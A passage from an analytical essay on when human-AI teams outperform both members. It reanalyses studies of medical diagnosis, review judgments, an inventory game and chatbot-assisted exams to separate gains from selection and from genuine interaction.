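Confidence is also a poor guide when most people share a misconception. Koriat tested this with pairs of lines and shapes chosen because their relative sizes are deceptive. When most people were wrong, the better member of a virtual pair was right 26.6% of the time, the weaker one 25.2%, and the more confident one only 19.9%. His explanation is that confidence depends on how widely people share an answer, not on whether it is true. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is likely to be more sure than someone who correctly says Canberra. *Confidence-weighted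 integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) accordingly gives two conditions for using confidence to combine the judgments of people and language models. Higher confidence must go with higher accuracy, and people and models must make different errors.

### When discussion does produce an answer

Students often do better on a question after discussing it, but they may only have copied a neighbour's answer. *Why Peer Discussion Improves Student Performance on In-Class Concept Questions* (Smith, Wood and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment designed to separate understanding from copying. Students in a university genetics course first answered a question alone, then discussed it with their neighbours and answered it again. Finally, they worked alone on a second question that tested the same concept in a different setting. According to *Research Bite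 #73*, a summary for teachers, the study involved 350 students, in groups of about three, and 16 pairs of questions.

The blog post *peer instruction works* (2012) reports that about 50% of the students were right at first and just under 70% were right after the discussion. Copying could account for all of that rise. If half the students know the answer and groups of three form at random, one group in eight has no member who knows it. If every other group adopted the right answer, 87.5% of the class would be right.

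The second question is more informative because students who had merely copied an answer would have had no advantage on it. More than 70% got it right. Smith and colleagues also found that understanding improved even when nobody in a discussion group had known the correct answer at first. Neither selection nor a rule applied to the first answers can explain that result, since no rule changes what a student can do alone on the next question.

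However, a second round of thinking might explain part of it. Students may understand a concept better after spending several minutes on it, even without discussion. Comparing students who discussed the questions with students who thought in silence for the same time would show how much the discussion added. Scheffer, in *A Summary and Commentary on Smith et al*, notes another limit: the questions were conceptual, not factual. Three students can work out a principle of genetics that none of them had grasped, but not a date that none of them knows.

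### What a claim of interaction has to rule out

These results suggest several comparisons for a study that credits interaction for a human-AI team's correct answers that neither party gave alone. All of them require researchers to record both parties' answers before any contact, preferably with each party's confidence and second choice.

The most direct comparison is with a rule that combines the same two answers. The rule could be a weighted average for prices, and pooled probabilities or a confusion matrix for diagnoses. Researchers should fit it on one set of cases and test it on another, as Steyvers and colleagues did, because a rule tuned on the test cases would look better than it is. A team that does no better than the rule may still have interacted, as Bang and colleagues' evenly matched pairs did, but the interaction added nothing measurable. By contrast, in the matching-bits example,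 no rule applied to the two guesses could help, but an exchange removed every error.

People also change their answers without any help. Koriat gave 50 students the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and for each item kept the answer the student was more confident in. On the items that most people got right, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5%. The improvement was smaller than with two different people, whose answers were almost unrelated. The person in a human-AI team usually gets a second look at the case as well as the AI's contribution, so the fair comparison is a person who answers, spends the same extra time on the case alone, and answers again.

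An AI may also answer differently the second time. Rastogi and colleagues could treat inconsistency as a human trait because they did not consider randomised models, and standard machine-learning models always give the same output for the same input. Language models, however, usually generate words partly at random. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Its recorded independent answer has a 70% chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, asking again has a 30% chance of producing the right one. If the model changes to the right answer during a conversation, the human may have had nothing to do with the change.

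A model that is wrong on most attempts can still be reliable if it answers repeatedly and its most common answer is used. If it gives the right answer on 40% of attempts and each of three wrong answers on 20%, the most common answer over many attempts will be the right one. Researchers should therefore ask the AI again with the same prompting, as many times as it answered in the conversation. If the human's messages included general requests such as "check your reasoning", the repeated runs should include them too.

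Guessing needs its own allowance in multiple-choice tasks. Suppose both parties are wrong, and the team drops their answers and picks at random from the remaining options. Its chance of being right is:

| Number of options | Both gave the same wrong answer | They gave different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Cannot happen |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 33% |

When a question has four options and the human and the AI choose different wrong ones, a team that rejects both and guesses between the other two will be right half the time. Over 40 such questions, luck alone would produce about 20 new correct answers. With three options, a team that rejects both wrong answers will always be right. This applies to the example from Hemmer and colleagues in which the two answers are "malignant" and "no cancer" and the truth is "benign", if these are the only three possibilities.

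Such guessing also discards correct answers, and a count of new correct answers doesn't include these losses. Suppose the parties disagree on 100 four-option questions and neither is right on 20 of them. If the team drops both answers on a random half of the 100 and guesses between the remaining two options, it will gain about five new correct answers but lose about 40 that one of its members had given.

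A study can also apply several of these controls at once by using a fitted rule to combine the human's second attempt with the AI's repeated answers. The resulting team has the same members, time and number of attempts as a real team, but no contact. If the real team does clearly better on the same cases, that is good evidence that the gain came from interaction. The study can also follow Smith and colleagues and then give the human a related problem to solve alone. If the human improves more on it than people who had only thought again, that would show that the human had retained something from the exchange.

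### What a past gain is evidence for

Ferrario and colleagues take complementarity to require an active exchange of information. They mention that such an exchange could result in averaging two numbers or choosing a class that neither party had proposed. The examples of the house and the three diseases show that both can happen without any exchange.

Their main argument does not depend on this point. Because complementarity can be established only after the fact, they ask what a record of it is useful for. They draw on *computational reliabilism*, the position in the philosophy of science that people are justified in accepting a computation's output if the process behind it is reliable, meaning that it usually gives adequate results for the task. They treat the human, the AI and their working procedure as one such process.

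On this view, past complementarity is "evidential rather than constitutive". It supports the belief that the process is reliable, and more reliable than either party would have been alone. This can give a patient who cannot judge a diagnosis some reason to accept it. The evidence is stronger if the gain was substantial and lasted through changes to the AI and its users.

Such a record is neither necessary nor sufficient. If the AI never makes mistakes, no team can beat it, yet a person who always defers to it is part of a reliable process. In another of their examples, a forensic examiner and a speaker-recognition tool usually agree, so working together improves the results only slightly. Courts can still rely on the laboratory because it validates the tool, limits its use to suitable recordings and has colleagues review the work. Conversely, a mathematics student who checks a language model's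 solutions step by step may often correct its errors and have it correct his. A classmate then has some reason to accept their joint answers, but would have a stronger one if someone had tested the model thoroughly on such problems.

This argument justifies trust in the whole process but doesn't identify which part produced the gain. A hospital whose doctors discuss each scan with an AI might have an excellent record because the discussions uncover new diagnoses, or because the final decisions amount to a good weighted average. The record supports trust in either case, but the hospital could replace the discussions with a formula only in the second.

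Cost makes the difference practical. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting the cost of working together from the gain:

net gain = gain over the better member − λ × cost

Here λ is the smallest improvement an institution requires for each unit of time or other resources it spends. Suppose that in a hospital, discussion lowers the error rate by 3 percentage points and takes five minutes per case, while a computed combination lowers it by 2 points and takes almost no time. If the hospital requires half a point per minute, the net gains are 0.5 points for discussion and 2 for the computed combination. The hospital would choose the computed combination, even though discussion gives more correct answers.

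## Does the gain exceed selection when the AI only gives advice?

In many experiments on human-AI teams, the AI only gives advice. It shows its answer, sometimes with its confidence or an explanation, and the person makes the final decision. The person can't ask the AI questions or point out its mistakes, and its answer never changes. Such a team can gain by selection or because the advice leads the person to a new correct answer. For yes-or-no questions, researchers can tell these two gains apart by counting.

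### Eight reliance patterns

Campagner and colleagues use *reliance patterns*, three digits that show whether the human alone, the AI and the team were right (1) or wrong (0). In pattern 011, for example, the human alone was wrong but the AI and the team were right, so the human accepted good advice. The table shows how often each of the eight patterns occurred among the endoscopists who diagnosed bowel lesions from video clips.

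| Pattern | What happened on a yes-or-no question | Endoscopists' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Everyone was right | 6,464 |
| 110 | The human gave up a right answer that the AI shared | 173 |
| 101 | The human kept a right answer against wrong advice | 954 |
| 100 | The human gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 540 |
| 011 | The human accepted right advice | 827 |
| 010 | The human kept a wrong answer against right advice | 251 |
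| 001 | The human gave up a wrong answer that the AI shared | 245 |
| 000 | Everyone was wrong | 1,126 |

The team was right in every pattern that ends in 1, and the human was right alone in every pattern that begins with 1. Patterns 111 and 101 are in both groups, so they cancel out when the human's total is subtracted from the team's. With N for the number of cases in a pattern, this leaves

gain over the human = (N₀₁₁ − N₁₀₀) + (N₀₀₁ − N₁₁₀)

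The same subtraction for the AI gives

gain over the AI = (N₁₀₁ − N₀₁₀) + (N₀₀₁ − N₁₁₀)

On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both right or both wrong have given the same answer. N₀₀₁ − N₁₁₀ is therefore the team's net gain from reversing shared answers, or the *reversal gain*. The rest of the team's gain is the *selection gain*, which comes from cases where the parties disagreed and the person had to choose.

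The endoscopists were right 359 more times with the AI than without it. Their selection gain was 827 − 540 = 287 and their reversal gain was 245 − 173 = 72, so about 80% of the improvement came from choosing well. Hemmer and colleagues' formulas count bad choices as collaborative losses, so they divide the same 359 into an inherent effect of 827 and a collaborative effect of −468.

### When selection is enough

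The theorem from the first section requires that, when the members disagree, the team is right more than half the time whichever member it sides with. This gives two conditions, which Campagner and colleagues call *human correction* (N₁₀₁ > N₀₁₀) and *algorithmic correction* (N₀₁₁ > N₁₀₀).

If a team never reverses a shared answer, N₀₀₁ and N₁₁₀ are both zero in the equations above. The reversal gain is then zero and the team can gain only by selection, which is why these conditions are enough for such a team.

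Only one condition needs checking if we know which member is more accurate. If the AI is more accurate, a team that beats the AI also beats the human, so only human correction needs checking. If the human is more accurate, only algorithmic correction needs checking.

Real people do sometimes reverse shared answers. Campagner and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem, whose condition amounts to both equations above giving a positive number. A team can meet this condition even when its reversals do more harm than good, as long as its selection gains exceed the loss.

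Many researchers use a different standard, *appropriate reliance*, under which people should accept right advice more than half the time and reject wrong advice more than half the time. A team can meet this standard and still get fewer cases right than the AI alone. Suppose only the AI is right in 100 cases and only the human is right in 30. A person who accepts the AI's advice in 60 of the 100 cases and rejects it in 20 of the 30 meets the standard, but gets 80 of these 130 cases right, while copying the AI every time would have gotten 100 right.

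### Seven sets of medical decisions

Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven sets of medical decisions. Medical professionals gave a diagnosis without help, then received the AI's answer and gave a final diagnosis. The researchers used a real AI for the spinal X-rays and the colorectal videos, and simulated the AI for the other five sets.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team | Perfect selection |
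|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Small-bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Spinal fractures, X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |

The teams in the last three rows beat both of their members. All seven teams fell short of perfect selection, by 7 to 17 percentage points. The teams in both of Hemmer and colleagues' experiments also fell short of it.

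Campagner and colleagues publish the pattern counts but do not divide the gains into selection and reversal. The table below does this by applying the equations above to their counts, with the better member as the baseline. The last two columns give the share of cases in which the team changed the answer after both members had been wrong, or after both had been right.

| Task | Gain over better member | Selection gain | Reversal gain | Changed when both wrong | Changed when both right |
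|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | −46 | −36 | −10 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Heart tracings | −30 | −31 | +1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| Bleeding risk | −288 | −239 | −49 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Small-bowel lesions | −21 | −14 | −7 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Spinal X-rays | +27 | +33 | −6 | 71.4% | 9.0% |
| Ulcerative colitis | +70 | +33 | +37 | 22.2% | 0.5% |
| Colorectal lesions | +359 | +287 | +72 | 17.9% | 2.6% |

Selection accounts for most of the gain in the colorectal data, and in the X-ray data the gain from selection is larger than the total gain. The reversal gain is the larger part of the total only in the colitis data.

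### Why four teams lost to the AI

In all four unsuccessful teams, the AI was more accurate than the people, and all four teams failed the test of human correction. Campagner and colleagues attribute this to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors in these four data sets did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often. The doctors accepted the AI's answer only 16 to 41% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, keeping their answer 85 to 91% of the time when only they were right.

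The colitis readers behaved much like the small-bowel readers. They accepted right advice about as often (34% of the time) and were somewhat worse at keeping their own right answers. Advice raised their accuracy by 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the small-bowel readers. Yet of the two teams, only the colitis team counts as a success, because its readers were more accurate than the AI, while the small-bowel readers were less accurate than theirs.

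The X-ray readers used advice better. They accepted the AI's answer in 38 of the 47 cases where only the AI was right, and kept their own answer in 45 of the 50 cases where only they were right.

### How the endoscopists decided whom to believe

The colorectal data come from *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022). The endoscopists had to say whether each lesion was an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The AI labelled the lesion on screen as the video played, and its label could change from one frame to the next or disappear.

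The AI never stated how confident it was, but the endoscopists inferred this from how steady the label was. Their impressions were useful, since the AI was right 91% of the time when they judged it very confident and 67% of the time when they judged it very unconfident. When they had originally disagreed with the AI about a lesion, they switched to its diagnosis 89% of the time if it seemed very confident and 28% of the time if it seemed very unconfident.

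The endoscopists also tended to be more accurate when they were more confident, and they were less likely to change a diagnosis they had been sure of. Good selection can work this way without any explanation from the AI, because the endoscopists only needed a sense of whether they or the AI was more reliable on a given lesion. Advice raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 61% for less experienced endoscopists, compared with 15% for experts.

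### When the program gives no clear answer

The endoscopists reported what they thought the AI's overall diagnosis was, and in about 1,500 of the 10,584 decisions they found it uncertain or had not noticed it. The AI's accuracy is 73% in the table, where all of these decisions count as errors, and 85% when they are excluded. This choice affects both the gain and its division.

So more than half of the AI's recorded "errors" were not wrong diagnoses. If an endoscopist first misdiagnosed a lesion, got no clear answer from the AI and then gave the right diagnosis, the pattern is 001, even though the endoscopist and the AI had no shared wrong answer to reverse. The endoscopists could also answer "uncertain", but did so in only about 2% of decisions.

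The scoring method also affects whether the team beat the AI, and by how much. Reverberi and colleagues also had an algorithm interpret the AI's changing labels. By that reading, the AI was right 79.3% of the time even with unclear outputs counted as errors, so the team's 80.2% exceeded the better member by 0.9 percentage points instead of 3.4. If coin tosses settled every unclear answer from both the AI and the team, the AI would reach about 82% and the team about 81%. The endoscopists clearly improved with advice, but their advantage over the AI depends on counting its unclear outputs as errors.

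### A second look can resemble a new answer

The endoscopists also watched all the videos twice, first without the AI's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with it. They diagnosed each lesion afresh the second time, so their answers could have changed even without the AI's help.

Inconsistency of this kind can produce a reversal gain by itself. Suppose an endoscopist watches 200 videos twice and never sees the AI's answers. The AI would be wrong on the 100 harder videos, where the endoscopist has a 50% chance of being right each time, and right on the 100 easier ones, where the endoscopist's chance is 90%. Between viewings, typically 25 of the harder videos will change from wrong to right and 25 from right to wrong, while nine of the easier videos will change in each direction.

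The endoscopist's accuracy stays the same, but the equations give a reversal gain of 25 − 9 = 16 and a selection gain of 9 − 25 = −16. In this example, half of the shared wrong answers change, but only a tenth of the shared right ones do. A large difference between those two rates therefore doesn't prove that the AI's advice caused anyone to find a new answer. In the real data, the same process could have inflated the reversal gain of 72 and hidden some of the selection gain. A group that watched the videos twice without the AI would have shown how large this effect was.

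Four of the other data sets suggest that advice alone seldom leads people to abandon an answer they share with the AI. In the knee MRI study, radiologists classified each scan as normal or abnormal, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final answer. In the 83 cases where both the radiologist and the AI were initially wrong, the radiologist changed the answer once. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues describe this study and several of the others in *Five Degrees of Separation*. In their formula for the accuracy of such teams, they assume that people reverse shared answers rarely enough to ignore.

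The colitis result is harder to explain. Readers changed their answers in 22% of the cases where both they and the AI had been wrong, compared with about 1% in the bleeding and small-bowel tasks, although all three tasks came from the same research project and used the same procedure. Readers had the same opportunity for a second look in all three, so the second look is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

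Doctors usually grade the activity of colitis on a scale with several levels. If the readers did so here, a reader could have said "mild" and the AI "severe" when the truth was "moderate". A final answer of "moderate" would then be a new correct answer, but someone could also reach it by averaging the two, as in the examples of the previous section. The equations would still give the right total, but the reversal gain would include such compromises.

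The X-ray study asked whether a fracture was present, so when a reader and the AI were both wrong, they should have given the same answer. However, the study is small. Campagner and colleagues describe 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, which would make 84 decisions, but their counts add up to 288. That total matches the 16 orthopaedists and 18 images that Cabitza and colleagues describe. The AI was wrong in 64 of the 288 decisions, or on four images if every reader saw the same output. The ten new correct answers in this data set therefore probably came from at most four X-rays. On the other X-rays, the readers gave up 16 correct answers that they had shared with the AI.

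### Advice against a rule that needs no contact

Cabitza and colleagues also used the diagnoses they had already collected to simulate an arrangement in which the doctors never saw the AI's answer. If the first doctor and the AI agreed, their answer stood; otherwise, a second doctor's independent diagnosis decided the case.

| Task | Doctor answers, then sees the AI | Second doctor settles disagreements |
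|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 77% | 87% |
| Heart tracings | 66% | 63% |
| Spinal X-rays | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy, three tasks together | 80% | 85% |

On a yes-or-no question, the second doctor's answer must match either the first doctor's or the AI's, so this rule can only select between them. It still did significantly better than advice on the knee scans and the endoscopy videos, and about equally well on the X-rays. The second doctor brings extra knowledge, so the two methods don't use the same team. But the rule doesn't require more work. The first doctor judges each case once and the second judges only the disputed ones, whereas a doctor who receives advice after answering judges every case twice.

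Of the seven data sets, the X-rays showed the largest team gain from advice. Selection reached the same accuracy there without any contact between the human and the AI.

Showing the AI's answer from the start gave better results in the two studies that tried it. The radiologists reached 84% on a separate set of knee scans, above the AI's 80%. On the heart tracings, a randomly assigned group reached 82%, above the AI's 70%.

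The heart-tracing figure is also slightly above the 80% that perfect selection would have given the group that answered first. This could be a sign of new correct answers, but the evidence is weak because the margin of error was 4 percentage points, the two groups were made up of different people, and the published figures for unaided accuracy in this study range from 54 to 59%. The study has no unaided answers from the readers who saw the AI first, so their decisions cannot be sorted into reliance patterns.

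### Gains where the AI is right, losses where it is wrong

The same gap exists in a much larger experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed. Of the 1,621 participants, 283 worked alone and 1,338 saw an AI's answer, confidence and, in most conditions, an explanation before giving their own answer. Participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered four-option logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Each AI's answers were fixed in advance and the same for everyone.

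| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| Team | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Perfect selection | 96.9% | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Share of the possible gain realised | 38% | 36% | 21% |
| Effect of advice when the AI was right (points) | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| Effect of advice when the AI was wrong (points) | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

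The teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone on all three tasks, but fell well short of perfect selection. Riedl and Weidmann calculated the perfect-selection score from the average accuracy of the people who worked alone, because no participant answered the same question both with and without the AI.

The individual choices are unknown, but the last two rows show that the whole net gain came from items the AI answered correctly. A new correct answer is possible only when the AI is wrong. The AIs were wrong on 23 items, eight in each set of reviews and seven on the LSAT, and on every one of them people with advice did worse on average than people without it. Wrong advice may have helped a few people by making them think, but it must have led more people away from the right answer.

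On average, wrong advice did not help people on any of the seven LSAT questions. This result is more informative than the one for reviews, where there are only two possible verdicts and wrong advice can offer little help. An LSAT question has four options, so a wrong answer with reasons attached could in principle help someone see a flaw and eliminate an option.

The medical decisions show a similar pattern when sorted by whether the AI was right. With advice, the endoscopists gained 654 right answers on colorectal lesions the AI got right and lost 295 on those it got wrong or left unclear. For colitis, they gained 159 and lost 89. In both tasks, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points where the AI failed, close to the losses in the reanalysis. The X-ray readers were an exception, gaining five right answers where the AI was wrong.

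The total gain depends on how often the AI is right, because its advice helps people when it is right and hurts them when it is wrong. If people reacted to advice on book reviews as they did here, an AI that was right less than 63% of the time would leave them worse off than working alone. Riedl and Weidmann also found that some people followed the AI much more readily than others. Those people did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, so a high score with one AI may partly reflect a habit that would lower their score with a less accurate one.

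They then asked whether the teams' advantage would hold for other items of the same kind, and it did for both sets of reviews. For the LSAT, the estimated advantage over the better member was 4.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of −2.1 to 9.9. The test had only 20 questions, so a different set might have shown no team gain.

### A stock-ordering game

Teams can also beat both members when they make a long series of connected decisions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a classroom experiment in which 69 participants managed the stock of a single product, choosing how much to order each round. They earned money on every unit sold and paid to store unsold stock. Shipments could arrive late or, in one game, never.

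A conventional algorithm recommended an order based on past demand. People who saw only this recommendation scored 0.466 on a scale of normalised profit. A language model that received the same recommendation and made the decisions itself scored 0.482. People who saw the language model's proposed order and its reasoning scored 0.534. Averaged over the three games, this was 10.2% above the better of the other two, a statistically significant difference. When the language model made the decisions and people could only give it general guidance every four rounds, the score was 0.464.

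The "human alone" in this comparison already had help from an algorithm, so the experiment measures what the language model adds to an assisted person. This baseline is realistic for a company that uses such algorithms, but unlike the baselines in the other studies, it is not an independent human answer.

The average score with AI advice can also exceed both the human average and the AI's score when no player beats the better of their own solo score and the AI's. Suppose one player would score 30 alone and another 70, and the AI scores 50. If the weaker player copies the AI and the stronger one ignores it, they score 50 and 70. Their average is then 60, compared with 50 for the two players alone and 50 for the AI.

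Baek and colleagues tested whether this could explain their result by comparing the full distributions of scores. For example, if 70% of people would score 50 or less with the better of their own play and the AI's, but only 30% score 50 or less when working with the AI, then at least 40% must have done better than their better option. The largest such difference at any score is the minimum share of people who gained, which was 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games.

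The lowest two of these figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Each group had only about 21 people, and two groups of that size drawn from the same population would show a largest difference of roughly 17 percentage points by chance. The average gain per person was also clearly positive only in the game with the 60% figure.

Even a player who truly beat both baselines may have done so by selection, choosing between their own order and the language model's in each round. In the game with lost shipments, the algorithm kept counting missing orders as stock on the way, and the language model sometimes did not detect this error. Players responded by ordering more than the language model proposed. A player who overruled the language model in those rounds and followed it in most others could earn more than either would have earned alone, even if every order was one that the player or the language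 model would have placed independently. An order between the two could also have been better than both, as with house prices.

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know what each player would have ordered in each round before seeing the proposal. Baek and colleagues point out that the usual method, asking for an answer first, does not suit a game in which every decision affects the next. A player who ordered too much in round three has a different problem in round four from one who ordered too little, so games played alone and games played with the AI soon stop being comparable round by round. Asking for a provisional order in every round would at least show whether the final order matched the player's provisional order or the AI's proposal, though the final order's effect on profit would still depend on what the player did later.

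## Does the gain exceed selection when people converse with the AI?

In a conversation, a person can ask the AI to explain a step, point out a mistake or supply a missing fact, which can change the AI's answer. This gives the team more ways to reach a correct answer that neither member had at the start. It is also harder to tell whether a team has reached such an answer, because an AI that answers differently from one conversation to the next has no single independent answer to compare with the team's.

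### An exam with a chatbot

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, into tasks for a person and a chatbot. The questions covered mathematics, physics and moral judgment. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. Participants could write freely to the chatbot but could not paste in the question, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer. About half of them, chosen at random, also gave their own answer before each conversation.

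Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed 667 participants' answers. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, they estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. They conclude that people did more than adopt the AI's answers. One reason they give is that even Llama helped, although it scored below the typical person.

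### Ability alone and ability with the AI

Their estimates come from item response theory, a method that educational testers use to measure people's ability and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In its simplest form,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having one ability when working alone and another when working with the AI. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit above it has a 73% chance. This model predicted held-out answers better than a version with a single ability per person.

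The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three. The people who did best alone were therefore likely, but not certain, to do best with the AI. Three answers are too few to rank individuals, so Riedl and Weidmann draw conclusions only about the group as a whole.

Collaborative ability, in their sense, covers everything that helps a person do well with the AI, including writing a clear prompt, asking for clarification and judging whether to accept the reply. That last skill is selection, so differences in collaborative ability do not show that anyone produced new answers.

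One of Riedl and Weidmann's results suggests that new answers were not the main part of the gain. Collaborative ability made more difference on questions that the AI tended to get right. They point out that they would expect the opposite if the skill consisted mainly of correcting the AI's mistakes.

Riedl and Weidmann also looked for what makes someone a good collaborator. They used a language model to rate each participant's messages for theory of mind, meaning signs that the person was considering what the AI knew or needed to know. Higher ratings were associated with better results in the conversations but had no clear link to results when participants worked alone. However, the ratings come from the same messages that the AI had to answer, so a well-written prompt could earn a high rating and get a good reply even if its author never thought about the AI's knowledge. Riedl and Weidmann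 accept that their data cannot establish the cause.

### How good was the AI alone?

The figures of 71% and 39% depend on how the AI had to answer. Chang and colleagues put each question to each model 50 times in each of several formats. In the *few-shot* format, the model received five sample questions with answers and could reply only with a letter. In the *free-text* format, it received the question and its options and could reply at any length, as it could in the conversations. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o was right 49% of the time in the few-shot format and 85% in free text, probably because it could work through a calculation before answering.

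The table averages their published results over all 396 questions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, few-shot | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |
| People who answered alone first, then used the AI | 78% | 73% |

The few-shot averages match the figures Riedl and Weidmann report for the AI alone. By that standard, teams using either model beat both of their members. But in free text, GPT-4o alone was about nine points more accurate than people who had its help. Those teams did worse than their better member, and therefore worse than perfect selection.

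The Llama teams did achieve complementary team performance, by roughly five to nine points. But if people's errors and Llama's were unrelated within each subject, perfect selection would have been right about 85% of the time, so these teams probably fell well short of that too.

Free text is the fairer baseline for a conversation because chatbots usually give worked answers, which the few-shot format prevents. GPT-4o leads Llama by 32 points in the few-shot format but by 23 in free text, while the teams that used them were five to nine points apart.

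### Gains on questions the AI "cannot solve"

Riedl and Weidmann separated the questions the AI could solve alone from those it could not, because people who only adopted the AI's answers should not improve on the second group. People improved on both. Someone with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly alone would have about an 80% chance with the AI's help if the AI could solve the question alone, and a 69% chance if it could not.

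"Unsolvable" here means that the AI was right in no more than half of its few-shot attempts. The AI can solve many such questions when it is free to write out its reasoning. Riedl and Weidmann report elsewhere that GPT-4o was wrong on 31% of questions and Llama on 58%. In free text, GPT-4o was wrong only 13% of the time across all questions. Even if all of those errors fell within the 31%, it would still have been right 58% of the time there (1 − 13/31 = 0.58). The same calculation gives at least 38% for Llama. People could therefore have improved on many "unsolvable" questions by asking the chatbot and copying its reply.

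Two related tests have the same weakness. People who gained most on the solvable questions also tended to gain most on the unsolvable ones (correlation 0.80). Riedl and Weidmann argue that copying would make this correlation weak, but the correlation would be strong if the chatbot often supplied the right answer to both kinds of question. They also found that 73% of the spread in collaborative ability remained after they adjusted for how often the AI was right alone. That adjustment also relied on the AI's solo score, and some people may simply be better than others at getting a correct answer from the AI and recognising it.

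In a pilot by Chang and colleagues, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one 66 times, and in 63 of those cases the new answer matched the one the AI gave in the conversation. This suggests that most corrections came from the AI, though the participants' messages may have helped the AI reach the right answer.

To answer the suspicion that their method always finds synergy, Riedl and Weidmann point to Bansal and colleagues' advice experiment, in which the method showed losses wherever the AI was wrong. But everyone who worked on those questions saw a wrong answer, whereas people working on an "unsolvable" question in the chatbot experiment may well have seen a right one. This difference, rather than the benefits of conversation, could explain the contrast between the two data sets.

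### When both would probably be wrong

Another analysis by Riedl and Weidmann avoids the few-shot problem because it uses free-text accuracy. For each person and question, they estimated the person's chance of being right alone, p, and the AI's, q. They then compared the team with two benchmarks on the pairs where both p and q were below 50%.

The lower benchmark is the result of always deferring to whichever partner is likelier to be right, so its accuracy is the larger of p and q. The higher one is the "truth wins" ceiling, which assumes that the team is right whenever at least one partner is:

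truth-wins ceiling = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

The ceiling is the expected accuracy of perfect selection if each partner makes one independent attempt. For example, if the person has a 40% chance of being right and the AI has a 30% chance, deferring to the partner more likely to be right gives 40% accuracy, and the ceiling is 58%.

On questions that both partners would probably miss, teams were 4.6 percentage points more accurate than they would have been by deferring to the partner more likely to be right (95% interval 0.9 to 8.1). Selection could explain this gain. In the example, exactly one partner is right 46% of the time and both are right 12% of the time. A person who picks the correct answer in 72% of the cases where only one partner has it would be right about 45% of the time, five points above the lower benchmark, without finding any new answers. Riedl and Weidmann treat results between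 the lower benchmark and the ceiling as a sign of well-judged selection, and infer that the partners built a solution together only when a team exceeds the ceiling.

The lower benchmark may also be too easy to beat. The researchers could not observe p, so they estimated it from a person's overall ability and the question's difficulty. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance on a question, and two people have true chances of 10% and 70% because only one of them has studied the topic. A model without this information might estimate 40% for both people, which would make the benchmark 40%. Actually deferring to whichever partner is more likely to be right would give 40% for one person and 70% for the other, an average of 55%. The truth-wins ceiling is unaffected in this example because it averages 64% with either the true or the estimated chances.

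The result was stronger for people one standard deviation above average in collaborative skill, after Riedl and Weidmann removed the part of that skill that solo ability predicts. On the same hard questions, these people exceeded the truth-wins ceiling by 7.0 points (interval 0.2 to 13.5), and by 9.0 points with Llama (interval 2.4 to 15.7). Riedl and Weidmann report no such excess for the average participant.

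This is the study's best evidence that conversations produced correct answers that neither partner would have given alone. The evidence is indirect, because the 7.0 points are a statistical model's prediction for people of a certain skill and no one counted the new answers. The lower end of the interval is also barely above zero.

The ceiling also allows each partner only one attempt, while an AI may answer several times in a conversation. With two independent answers from the AI, the ceiling in the example would rise from 58% to 71%:

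1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.3)(1 − 0.3) = 0.706

Repeated attempts may not account for the whole excess, because no real person would always recognise the right answer among the three. But the extra 13 points are larger than the excess, and the analysis does not control for them with the method described earlier, in which the AI answers repeatedly without the person's help.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

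Riedl and Weidmann also tested for synergy with *partial information decomposition*, a method that splits the information two sources provide about an outcome into separate quantities. Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose this method in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* as a common standard for claims that a whole is more than the sum of its parts, whether the parts are components of a neural network, several AI agents, or a person and an AI.

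The method measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a fair coin toss. For a human H, an AI A and an outcome Y, it gives

total information = unique to H + unique to A + redundant + synergistic

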